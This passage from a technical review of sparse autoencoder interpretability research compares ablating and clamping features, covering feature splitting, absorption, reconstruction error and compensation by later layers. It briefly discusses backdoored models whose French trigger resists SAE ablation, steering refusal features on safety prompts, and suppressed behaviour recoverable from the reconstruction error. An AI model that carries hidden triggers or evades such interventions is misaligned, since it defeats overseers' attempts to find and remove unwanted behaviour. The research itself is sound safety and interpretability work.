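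The difference between joint and single suppression is less certain. It is based on seven flagged completions, four of them recipes, and responses to the same prompt are not independent. The 95% intervals for the two rates, 4.8–18.7% and 0.2–6.0%, overlap slightly. The three related features stand out for the kind of damage they cause, but some of the unrelated groups did more damage by other measures. One of those groups caused word loops or similar failures in 54.2% of completions.

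Matching the size of the edits also changes the result when raising features. At +500, raising the philosophy feature alone put philosophical words into none of 45 practical answers, while raising the three features together put them into 32 of 36 (89%). At +1,000, which matches the joint edit in size, the single feature put them into 25 of 45 (56%), so most of the apparent advantage of combining features came from the larger edit. The single feature's effect was also far from proportional, since doubling the edit took it from none of the answers to more than half. Both effective edits made the text badly repetitive, so the result shows a change in vocabulary more than usable control.

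On Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the edit explains even more of the gap when features are pushed down. At a coefficient of −10, pushing three features together broke 20.8% of practical answers, while pushing a single feature broke none. Lengthening the single-feature push to match the joint push raised its figure to 12.5%, and vocabulary variety was then about equally low for the two edits (0.27 and 0.30). Pushes of the same length in random directions broke no answers and left variety at 0.90. When features were pushed up, the joint push still reduced variety much more than a single-feature push of equal length, to 0.42 compared with 0.79.

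### Damage to unrelated tasks and necessity

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three features as jointly necessary for what they call grounded composition, the ability to fill a text's structure with sensible content. The recipe results are weak evidence for this. The researchers chose these features for being more active in philosophical answers than in practical ones, so an ablation probably has little to remove on a recipe. Suppression at −500 adds a large vector in the opposite direction, which could disrupt the recipe even if the model never uses these features when writing one.

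The Gemma results strengthen this objection. Raising three features together at +200 damaged 58.3% of practical answers, while random pushes of the same length damaged 1.7%. With the features raised, the tomato soup recipe included phrases such as "human-made human-created". Raising a feature does not remove it, so answers can collapse this way even when the model has lost nothing it needs.

Failing to write a recipe would also not show that the features are necessary for their own concept. To test that, we would ask Qwen introspective questions, set the three features to zero together wherever they are active, and count how often it still writes about consciousness and existence. The recipes would serve as a control and should stay intact. Strong joint suppression reduced the share of introspective answers containing philosophical vocabulary from 75% to zero, but it also damaged the recipes,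 so the loss of vocabulary could be part of a general breakdown.

### Features with many close neighbours

An SAE dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so some decoder directions lie close together. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, adding $\alpha$ units of one moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether this overlap makes crowded features easier to steer.

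They chose features related to refusal and steered each one upwards on 100 safety-related prompts. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They measured crowding by the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation in the table means crowded features needed smaller coefficients. The table leaves out features that never reached the target.

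| Model | Layer | Features | Rank correlation between crowding and coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 24 | 54 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18 | 98 | about 0 |

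The relationship is moderate at best and nearly vanishes in Gemma's layer 24, where strong steering made the text break down. In Qwen3, crowded features were more likely never to reach the target. Khan and colleagues tried only eight positive coefficients, and most features needed one of the same two or three, so the rankings are coarse.

They also found some evidence for the mechanism. The neighbours of easily steered features pointed about 3.4 times as strongly in the general direction of refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Steering an easy feature therefore seems to push other refusal features too. The study covers only features chosen for refusal, so it provides little evidence about crowded features whose neighbours represent something else.

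In a fully linear network, crowding would strengthen steering and ablation equally, because subtracting a feature also moves the activation along its neighbours. Crowding can favour steering if later layers respond to each direction only when its value is positive, as an SAE encoder does. Suppose a feature has five neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.3 to it, and all six contribute equally to refusal. If the neighbours are off, raising the feature by 4 raises each of them by 1.2, so the total rises by 10. Lowering the feature from 4 to zero leaves the neighbours off, so the total falls by only 4.

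In this example, steering has two and a half times the effect of an equally long ablation. A stronger clamp can widen the difference by pushing more distant neighbours past the level at which they have an effect. But if the neighbours are already active at more than 1.2, the two edits have equal effects again. Researchers could test this by comparing ablation and steering on crowded and isolated features, but Khan and colleagues measured only upward steering.

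The researchers report one contrary result, in which lowering a feature seems to have a larger effect than raising it. In layer 36 of the larger Gemma model, 46 of 100 features never raised refusals enough, even at a coefficient of 20, yet refusals fell substantially at −20. But the researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which a model doesn't use when it writes nonsense. Their classifier agreed with an independent judge on only half of the responses at +20, so the fall at −20 may be partly due to the text breaking down.

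If crowded features push their neighbours, they should also have more side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tested 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of each feature's direction at the last token. Duan counted how many of a fixed set of later features changed noticeably and measured how consistent the effect on the logits was across contexts.

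In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features moved, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the overall size of a feature's direct effect on the logits was a better predictor. Prediction was weakest in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Crowding is therefore only one source of side effects, and its importance varies between models and SAEs.

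Duan then used such predictors to choose GPT-2 features that should have few side effects, and tested them on new text. For the same overall effect on the logits, steering these features changed about 13% fewer downstream features than steering those predicted to have more side effects. The advantage held at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2, so predictions made for weak steering may fail for strong clamps. Duan did not test ablation either.

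### Edits of equal size in both directions

Edit size explains much of the difference between clamping and ablation. A clamp can push the model off a plateau that an ablation stays within, and a large edit damages text even when its direction is random. In the steering grid, matching the length of the edits greatly reduced one gap between joint and single steering and nearly closed another. The bat question fits this pattern, since the answer changed only after the feature had gone well below zero.

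The size of an edit doesn't explain what a steered model writes, because edits of the same size in random directions don't produce the same effects. Large edits also aren't always needed, since the language features worked at roughly their natural strength. If zeroing one of them in French text had a weak effect, that would be hard to attribute to the size of the edit.

A fair test would compare zeroing a feature with doubling it on tokens where it is active at no more than half its maximum. Both edits would then be the same size and keep the feature within its natural range. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much any small disturbance affects the model.

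Experiments should measure the effect as a change in logits, or use prompts where the token's probability has room to rise and fall. If a token has a probability of 90%, adding 1 to its logit, with the other logits fixed, raises the probability to 96%, while subtracting 1 lowers it to 77%. At a starting probability of 1%, adding 1 changes the probability more than subtracting 1 does. A comparison based on probabilities alone could therefore make either edit look stronger, depending on the prompt.

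Lindsey's preliminary experiment at Anthropic, which used the same two edits, comes closest to this design. According to Lee and Heimersheim, ablation had a much greater effect than doubling in that experiment, the reverse of the usual asymmetry. They suggest a connection with their own finding that pushes which subtract part of the original activation change GPT-2's predictions more than pushes which don't. The starting probability may also contribute, since an active feature often supports a token the model already favours.

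Normalisation can add to the difference, but only for large features. If a feature makes up half the length of the vector and is at right angles to the rest, doubling it raises its share of the rescaled vector's length from 0.5 to about 0.76, while ablating it lowers the share to zero. For a feature that makes up 8% of the length, the two changes are almost equal in size.

Enkhbayar's insecure-code experiment also compared zeroing with doubling, but left little room for an increase. No published study seems to have run the full test, with random controls and features already known to steer generated text. Lindsey's result still gives reason to doubt that raising a feature is inherently more powerful than removing it.

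## Tests for information split across several features

If the SAE has divided a concept among several features, or failed to capture part of it, the model can still use the remaining information after one feature is ablated. This affects a strong clamp less, because a large enough push along one feature's direction can supply the concept by itself. But the remaining information can reduce an ablation's effect only on prompts where it is present, and SAEs often divide a concept into features that are active on different tokens.

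### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature of the smaller dictionary often becomes several narrower ones. The training objective encourages this feature splitting. Suppose that text about algebra adds two perpendicular components to the activation. One has length 4 and occurs in all mathematical text, while the other has length 3 and occurs only with algebra. The table shows three ways to represent this example.

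| Features active on algebra text | Sum of activations | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | 4 | 3 |
| General mathematics and the algebra component | 7 | 0 |
| One algebra feature that contains both components | 5 | 0 |

A small dictionary may only have room for a general mathematics feature. A larger one can have separate features for algebra, geometry and other subjects, each of which includes the shared mathematics component. Training favors this over combining a general feature with a specific one. Both options give an exact reconstruction, but the single feature incurs a penalty of 5 instead of 7.

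In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a simple case in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where an SAE on the first layer has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". To count such splits, they trained classifiers for each letter on the best single feature, then the best two, and so on, and looked for a jump in F1 score when they added a feature. They found more splits in sparser SAEs.

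Splitting of this kind should not weaken ablation on tokens where the ablated feature is active. On algebra text, ablating the algebra feature also removes the shared mathematical component, because no other feature carries it there. But the ablation will look weak if researchers average its effect over a mathematics test that is mostly geometry. Clamping the algebra feature adds the shared component to any text. A study that clamps on every token but ablates over a broad benchmark could therefore find an asymmetry, even though each feature matters wherever it is active.

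*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a less tidy version called feature sharding. An SAE may learn several colour features that add nearly the same direction, each active only when colour coincides with something unrelated, such as gendered language or a position in the text. In one pair of features with similar directions, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but only 7 of those times overlapped. Clamping either feature in such a pair would push the activation almost the same way, while ablating one would leave the direction in place wherever the other is active. Labels make this worse, because a researcher who finds one colour feature has no obvious reason to look for another.

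Vision models have a similar problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) traces it to a training loss that treats neighbouring image patches as if they were independent. The loss therefore doesn't penalize breaking a concept into fragments, and the feature that supposedly detects the concept stays inactive on some patches that show it.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature in the dictionary fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature carries its information there. Chanin and colleagues discovered this while studying how Gemma 2 spells. They gave the model a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and edited the activation at the word itself. They scored each edit by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters.

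In layer 3, feature 6510 appears to represent words that start with S. It identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Another feature, 1085, is active on variants of "short". When Chanin and colleagues ablated the features active on "short", 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's prediction of the first letter.

The researchers had also trained a linear probe to detect words that start with S. The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as 6510 is on the other S words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as 6510 does on those words. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect on spelling was no longer significant. Nearly all of the original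 effect had therefore come from a component that makes up about 1.4% of the feature's squared length (0.12²).

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement for the same reason that it rewards splitting. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues used four true features with directions of length one, at right angles to each other. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Representing both with separate SAE features costs a total activation of 2. One SAE feature along their sum costs

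$$\|d_0 + d_1\| = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

and reconstructs the activation just as well. The SAE learned this combined feature, and its feature for $d_0$ became active only when feature 1 was absent. An SAE that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their activations has a similar incentive, because absorption frees a place for something else.

Ablating feature 6510 on "short" has no effect because its activation there is already zero. Raising its activation there would add the "starts with S" direction, although the study did not test this. Absorption can therefore make clamping change the model more than ablating does for the feature whose label fits best, while ablating a feature with a less obvious label has a strong effect on the same word.

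The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted absorption only when the main features were completely inactive and ablating one other feature had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. This excludes words on which the main feature is weakly active or several features share the content. Ablating any single feature should do little in those cases, so the absorption rate is a poor guide to how often splitting weakens ablations.

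A sparser SAE has more feature absorption, which makes the important feature harder to find from its label. But fewer of its features are active on any one token, so the content can be split across fewer of them, as in the sparsest SAEs of the backdoor experiments.

Newer training methods reduce the overlap between features without removing it. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty meant to reduce splitting and absorption. With this penalty, each feature's direction was less similar to its nearest neighbour's than in two common designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and slightly less similar than in OrtSAE, an earlier method with the same aim. Lower similarity should make ablations cleaner, but measuring similarity cannot confirm that it does.

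### Carrying ablations between SAEs

If a feature belongs to the model and not just to one SAE, a second SAE trained on the same layer should contain a feature whose ablation has the same effect. If the second SAE splits the feature, ablating the pieces together should have that effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested both predictions by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

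Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn each patch of an image into a vector. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and matched every sampled feature to one feature in each of the other four SAEs. The matching made the decoder directions agree as closely as possible. Li then ablated a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

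$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

The sums run over images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. An ablation counted as carried over if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

For each feature, Li also built two replacements from multiple features of the second SAE. One was a sum of up to eight features, chosen one at a time to approximate what the original feature contributes. The other was a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. The table shows how many of the 2,560 comparisons passed in each setting.

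| Setting | Best single match | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

When Li paired features with the wrong matches, none of the 1,536 comparisons in any setting passed, so the successes are not due to chance. But most ablations failed to carry over in two of the three settings, and combining features barely helped. If the second SAE had split many of the first SAE's features into several features, combining them should have made many of the failed ablations carry over.

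The replacements would miss cases where the first SAE splits a feature that the second keeps whole. For example, the first SAE might have a feature for colour in one kind of context, while the second may have only a general colour feature, and no simple sum of the second SAE's features would recover the narrower one. The two SAEs might also divide the same content differently.

Most of the failures seem to originate at the edited layer. Li calculated how far apart the two contributions were there, before any later layer had processed them:

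$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the two features' overall activation sizes, $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, and $\rho$ measures how closely their activations agree across patches. A threshold of 0.25 on this quantity predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of the pairs. If two features had the same direction and size but a $\rho$ of 0.5, the quantity would be 1, far above the threshold. So matching directions are not enough, as the colour example also suggests.

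Li's edits are ablations in the strict sense, but they were made in an image encoder, which does not predict a next token or write text, and whose patches are not arranged like the words of a sentence. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ablation would carry over in a language model. They also concern whether two ablations have the same effect, not whether that effect is large, and Li did not steer any features.

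### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants. Features for the same word are easy to find in different SAEs. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active and measured the word's logit. In 178 of 208 layers across several language models and SAEs, this lowered the logit significantly more than ablating other features with similar activation.

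The effects were usually small. For features tied to ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the total, the word's logit fell by 0.063 on average, lowering its odds by about 6%. The choice of measure probably contributed, because the researchers took the logit at positions where the word had just appeared. This measured how strongly the model predicted that the word would be repeated, which may have little to do with how it uses the word.

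A second measurement tests for splitting more directly. The researchers applied the logit lens to the edited vector in the same layer and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. Later layers can't have restored the word at that point, so a stable rank means either that the rest of the vector still supports the word or that the feature contributed little to begin with.

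| Model | SAE family | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma Scope | 71% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma Scope | 91% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama Scope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | Llama Scope | 96% |

Llama Scope appears in this table only with Llama-based models, so the contrast Cho and colleagues emphasise between it and the other SAE families could be due to the model. The two rows for Gemma 3 are a cleaner comparison because the model is the same. The word kept its rank after 91% of ablations with one SAE family and 68% with the other, so how much of a word's content one feature holds seems to depend partly on the SAE. This agrees with the in-context tasks, where the size of the ablation effect varied greatly between three dictionaries for the same layer.

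### The reconstruction error

Even if researchers ablate every active feature that carries a concept, some of the concept may remain in the reconstruction error, which the standard procedure adds back unchanged. In the truth-probe experiment, Tiwari and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.89 between the reconstructions and the original activations, with a squared error of 0.21 after normalisation. This implies an error about 46% as long as the activation, or about eight times as long as what ablating their 16 shared features removed. But the error's length does not show that it held anything relevant to the answers.

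*ScopeSAE* (2026) tests this more directly for one SAE design. It divides the reconstruction error into a part aligned with the model's prediction and a part at right angles to it. Adding the aligned part to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss in predicting text by 0.111, so the features had missed useful information, while adding the other part raised the loss by 0.33. Unusually, this SAE's reconstructions predict text better than the original activations do, so the errors of other SAEs may well contain more useful information. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed through selected features can still be recovered from the rest of the activation, mainly from the reconstruction error.

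### What joint ablation should do

If single ablations have weak effects because the information is split across several features, ablating all of those features together should produce the missing effect. How the joint effect compares with the single-feature effects depends on how the model uses the features. In this invented example, two features carry a concept that contributes 4 to a logit difference.

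| How the model uses the two features | Effect of ablating one | Effect of ablating both | Both compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds their contributions | 2 | 4 | Equal |
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | Larger |
| It needs both | 4 | 4 | Smaller |

Splitting information across features weakens the effect of ablating a single feature in the first two rows but not in the third. The clearest sign that one feature can substitute for another is that ablating them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

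Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern for French in the smaller Gemma 2. In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by significantly more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum in every layer.

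This result fits the prediction, with two reservations. Deng and colleagues projected out the features' directions instead of zeroing their activations, which also removes what other carriers add along those directions. The experiment is therefore a better test of removing all the carriers but weaker evidence about feature ablation. The joint edit is also larger than either single edit. If a single removal stays within an activation plateau and the joint removal leaves it, the joint effect can exceed the sum of the single effects even when neither feature can replace the other.

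The opposite pattern appears in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a companion study that ablated 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways. The median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects was 0.74, and no pair had a joint effect larger than the sum. Features that can replace each other should have joint effects larger than the sum, although the paper interprets the smaller effects as redundancy. We would expect smaller effects if both features feed a step that ablating either one already disrupts. The study used a biological model and measured changes in later SAE features, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with text.

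In language models, the joint effect of several features is also hard to predict from their individual effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports experiments that steered several features at once while a model answered multiple-choice questions. Predicting the joint effect by adding up the single-feature effects left a residual of 0.64, and allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 0.39. Across six SAEs for Gemma 3, reconstruction accuracy was almost unrelated to errors in predicting joint effects, so features still need to be tested together even when an SAE reconstructs activations well.

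### Joint ablations in language models

Ablating features jointly often had large effects on the in-context tasks, but Hoang and colleagues note that this does not make every ablated feature necessary. One feature in each group could have caused most of the effect, without any splitting. The result supports the splitting explanation only if ablating the same features one at a time has much weaker effects. Munigety's joint experiments used features for different names, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's pushed features far below zero, so neither tests splitting.

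The truth-probe experiment gives mixed evidence that information is split across features. Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed about three times as many answers as zeroing the 16 features closest to it, so much of the direction's influence came from outside those 16, either from other features or from the reconstruction error. But zeroing the best choice of 16 features changed nearly as many answers as the projection, so some of the apparent splitting came from choosing the features poorly.

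As Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the features that ranked high for both the probe and the model, the share of changed answers peaked at about 96 features and then fell. The lowest-ranked features in the group pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others. A weak effect from joint ablation can therefore mean that the group includes features that oppose each other, not that the model has further copies of the concept. Researchers can check for this by recording the sign of each feature's effect before ablating them together.

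The French trigger in the smaller backdoored model provides the best evidence that a dictionary can miss some of what carries a behaviour. In the same layer, ablation barely weakened the trigger with SAEs trained on the ordinary data mix, but greatly weakened it with an SAE trained on more examples of the trigger. Antoun and colleagues left out the reconstruction error, so the error at the edited tokens cannot have preserved the trigger when they used the ordinary SAEs. Later layers did not restore the behaviour after ablation with the other SAE. The ordinary SAEs' features had therefore probably missed much of what carried the trigger in that layer.

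## Studies of how the network compensates for an ablation

The fourth explanation is that later layers compensate for an ablation. Compensation is a property of the model, whereas feature splitting depends on the dictionary and might disappear with another SAE on the same layer. The main studies of compensation ablated attention layers, attention heads or neurons, so their results apply to SAE features only by analogy.

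### The Hydra effect and self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation.

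For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's logit than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

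Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

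Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it more than offset the ablation, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as rough. The effect should usually be much smaller for a single SAE feature. For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and is at right angles to the rest of a vector of length 50, ablating it shortens the vector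 by about 0.3%. Rescaling would then add only about 0.06 to a logit of 20.

The other mechanism they describe is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the lost function. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

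### Compensation as a proportional response

An ordinary ablation tests only one edit size, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. To tell them apart, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the edit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that compensation is a response already present in the undamaged model.

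In one study, researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, and the researchers kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, had a large influence on the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the other statement in the pair removed 53–57% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer.

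Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, the researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, so its value is the same for both, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. Doses below −1 overshoot the partner's value, and the researchers tested doses down to −7.

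At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron, or another direction that the model writes in, supported the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. For doses between −1 and 1, this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

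A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more as the core's signal gets stronger, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 directions that could read the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not hold for the whole model, because the researchers picked directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

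One compensating neuron, in layer 38 of the larger Gemma 2, promotes the word "wrong". The table shows its total contributions on true and false statements, compared with the line fitted between −1 and 1.

| Dose | Fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| −3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| −7 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In the unmodified model, the neuron pushes the output away from the correct verdict. This effect shrinks as the core's signal weakens, and once the signal has reversed, the neuron pushes the output toward the original verdict. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the neuron had switched on to repair the damage.

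The evidence is stronger for a smooth response than for a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at held-out doses of ½ and −½. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve predicted the responses there better. The model's weights provide some further support, since directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82).

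Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out real backups, which would do nothing in the normal model and become active only after an ablation. In their main experiments, they also tested only one task and read the answer from a single token.

They repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using the name task described earlier. Previous work had found heads in layers 10 and 11 that seem to take over when researchers ablate the main name-copying heads in layer 9. Of the ten later heads that the edit could affect, seven followed the proportional pattern, and all seven were counterweights. A head already known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope.

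Munigety's name features came from layer 9 of the same model. If these features carry what the layer-9 heads write, ablating them should also weaken the opposing output of the later heads, so compensation may partly explain why the effect was small. Repeating the ablation with the later heads held at their original outputs would show how much compensation reduced the effect.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale

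Setting a core neuron to any value $v$ amounts to choosing a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

In this invented example, a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner.

| Edit | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation (set to 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | −2 | 2 |
| Resampled from a true statement (set to 6) | 1 | −1 |
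| Resampled from a false statement (set to 2) | −1 | 1 |

Mean ablation removes the neuron's information about truth. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, depending on the draw. The three methods can therefore give different results even if the model follows the same rule in responding to each. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the variation between random draws in resampling studies.

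Mean ablation is neutral only on average. When a neuron's activation barely differs between two statements, $\Delta$ is small, and even a small difference between $m$ and the overall mean produces a large dose. In the study's data, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1.

Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature. If a feature is active at 4 on one prompt and off on the partner prompt, ablating it on the first prompt is a dose of −1, which moves it all the way from one naturally occurring value to the other.

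The choice of ablation method still matters when researchers ablate part of a model to find out what drives a feature. In one small experiment, a researcher trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. The researcher then ablated attention heads in that layer on 2,000 artificial sequences containing a repeated token. Setting one head's output to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing it with the head's mean output raised the activation by 7%.

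Mean ablation may have given the wrong answer here, because the researcher took the mean over the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. The mean therefore preserved anything the head writes whenever there is a repetition, which may be what the feature needs. Using a mean over text without repetitions would test this. The researcher studied only one model, one layer and one size of SAE, did not try resampling, and took the effect sizes from a single run. The experiment also measured how a feature responds when a head is ablated, so it doesn't show how the model responds when a feature is ablated.

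### What proportional compensation predicts for clamping

Ahmad and colleagues did not study clamped SAE features, and the argument here extends their equation to a case they did not test. Suppose that each unit of a feature's activation adds $g$ to a logit, and that later counterweights cancel a fraction $\rho$ of this. Moving the feature by $\delta$ then changes the logit by

$$(1 - \rho)\,g\,\delta.$$

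If a feature has activation $a$, clamping it to a higher value $c$ has $(c - a)/a$ times the effect of ablating it, for any $\rho$. Proportional compensation weakens both edits by the same factor, so it cannot by itself explain why clamping changes the logits more.

Compensation could make ablation look ineffective when researchers count changed answers. Suppose the right answer leads by 3, and the feature contributes 4 to that lead. Without compensation, ablating the feature changes the answer. With 70% compensation, the lead falls by only 1.2 and the answer stays the same. A strong clamp in the opposite direction could still change it.

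Compensation can widen the gap in the logits themselves only if it has a limit or responds differently to increases and decreases in the feature's activation. The next table shows the change in the logit for a feature whose activation starts at 4 and that adds 1 to the logit per unit of activation.

| Compensation | Set to 0 | Doubled to 8 | Clamped to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | +4 | +96 |
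| 70% | −1.2 | +1.2 | +28.8 |
| 70%, but never more than 6 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +90 |
| 70%, only when the feature falls | −1.2 | +4 | +96 |

In the first two rows, the clamp has 24 times the effect of the ablation. When the counterweights have a limit, the ratio rises to 75 because the clamp exceeds what they can offset, but edits of equal size still have equal effects. Zeroing and doubling the feature have different effects only in the last row.

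The contribution of the Gemma neuron described above barely rises between doses of −5 and −7, and Ahmad and colleagues found similar saturation in most of the directions they tested. These large doses resemble steering in that, for one statement in each pair, they push the core neuron above both of its natural values, much as a clamp does to an inactive feature.

If large edits overwhelmed the model's compensation, each further step of equal size should have a larger effect than the one before. The table gives a rough check, using the margins that Ahmad and colleagues report. It shows how much the margin for the correct verdict, summed over true and false statements, falls with each step.

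| Model | From 1 to −1 | From −1 to −3 | From −3 to −5 | From −5 to −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10.3 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

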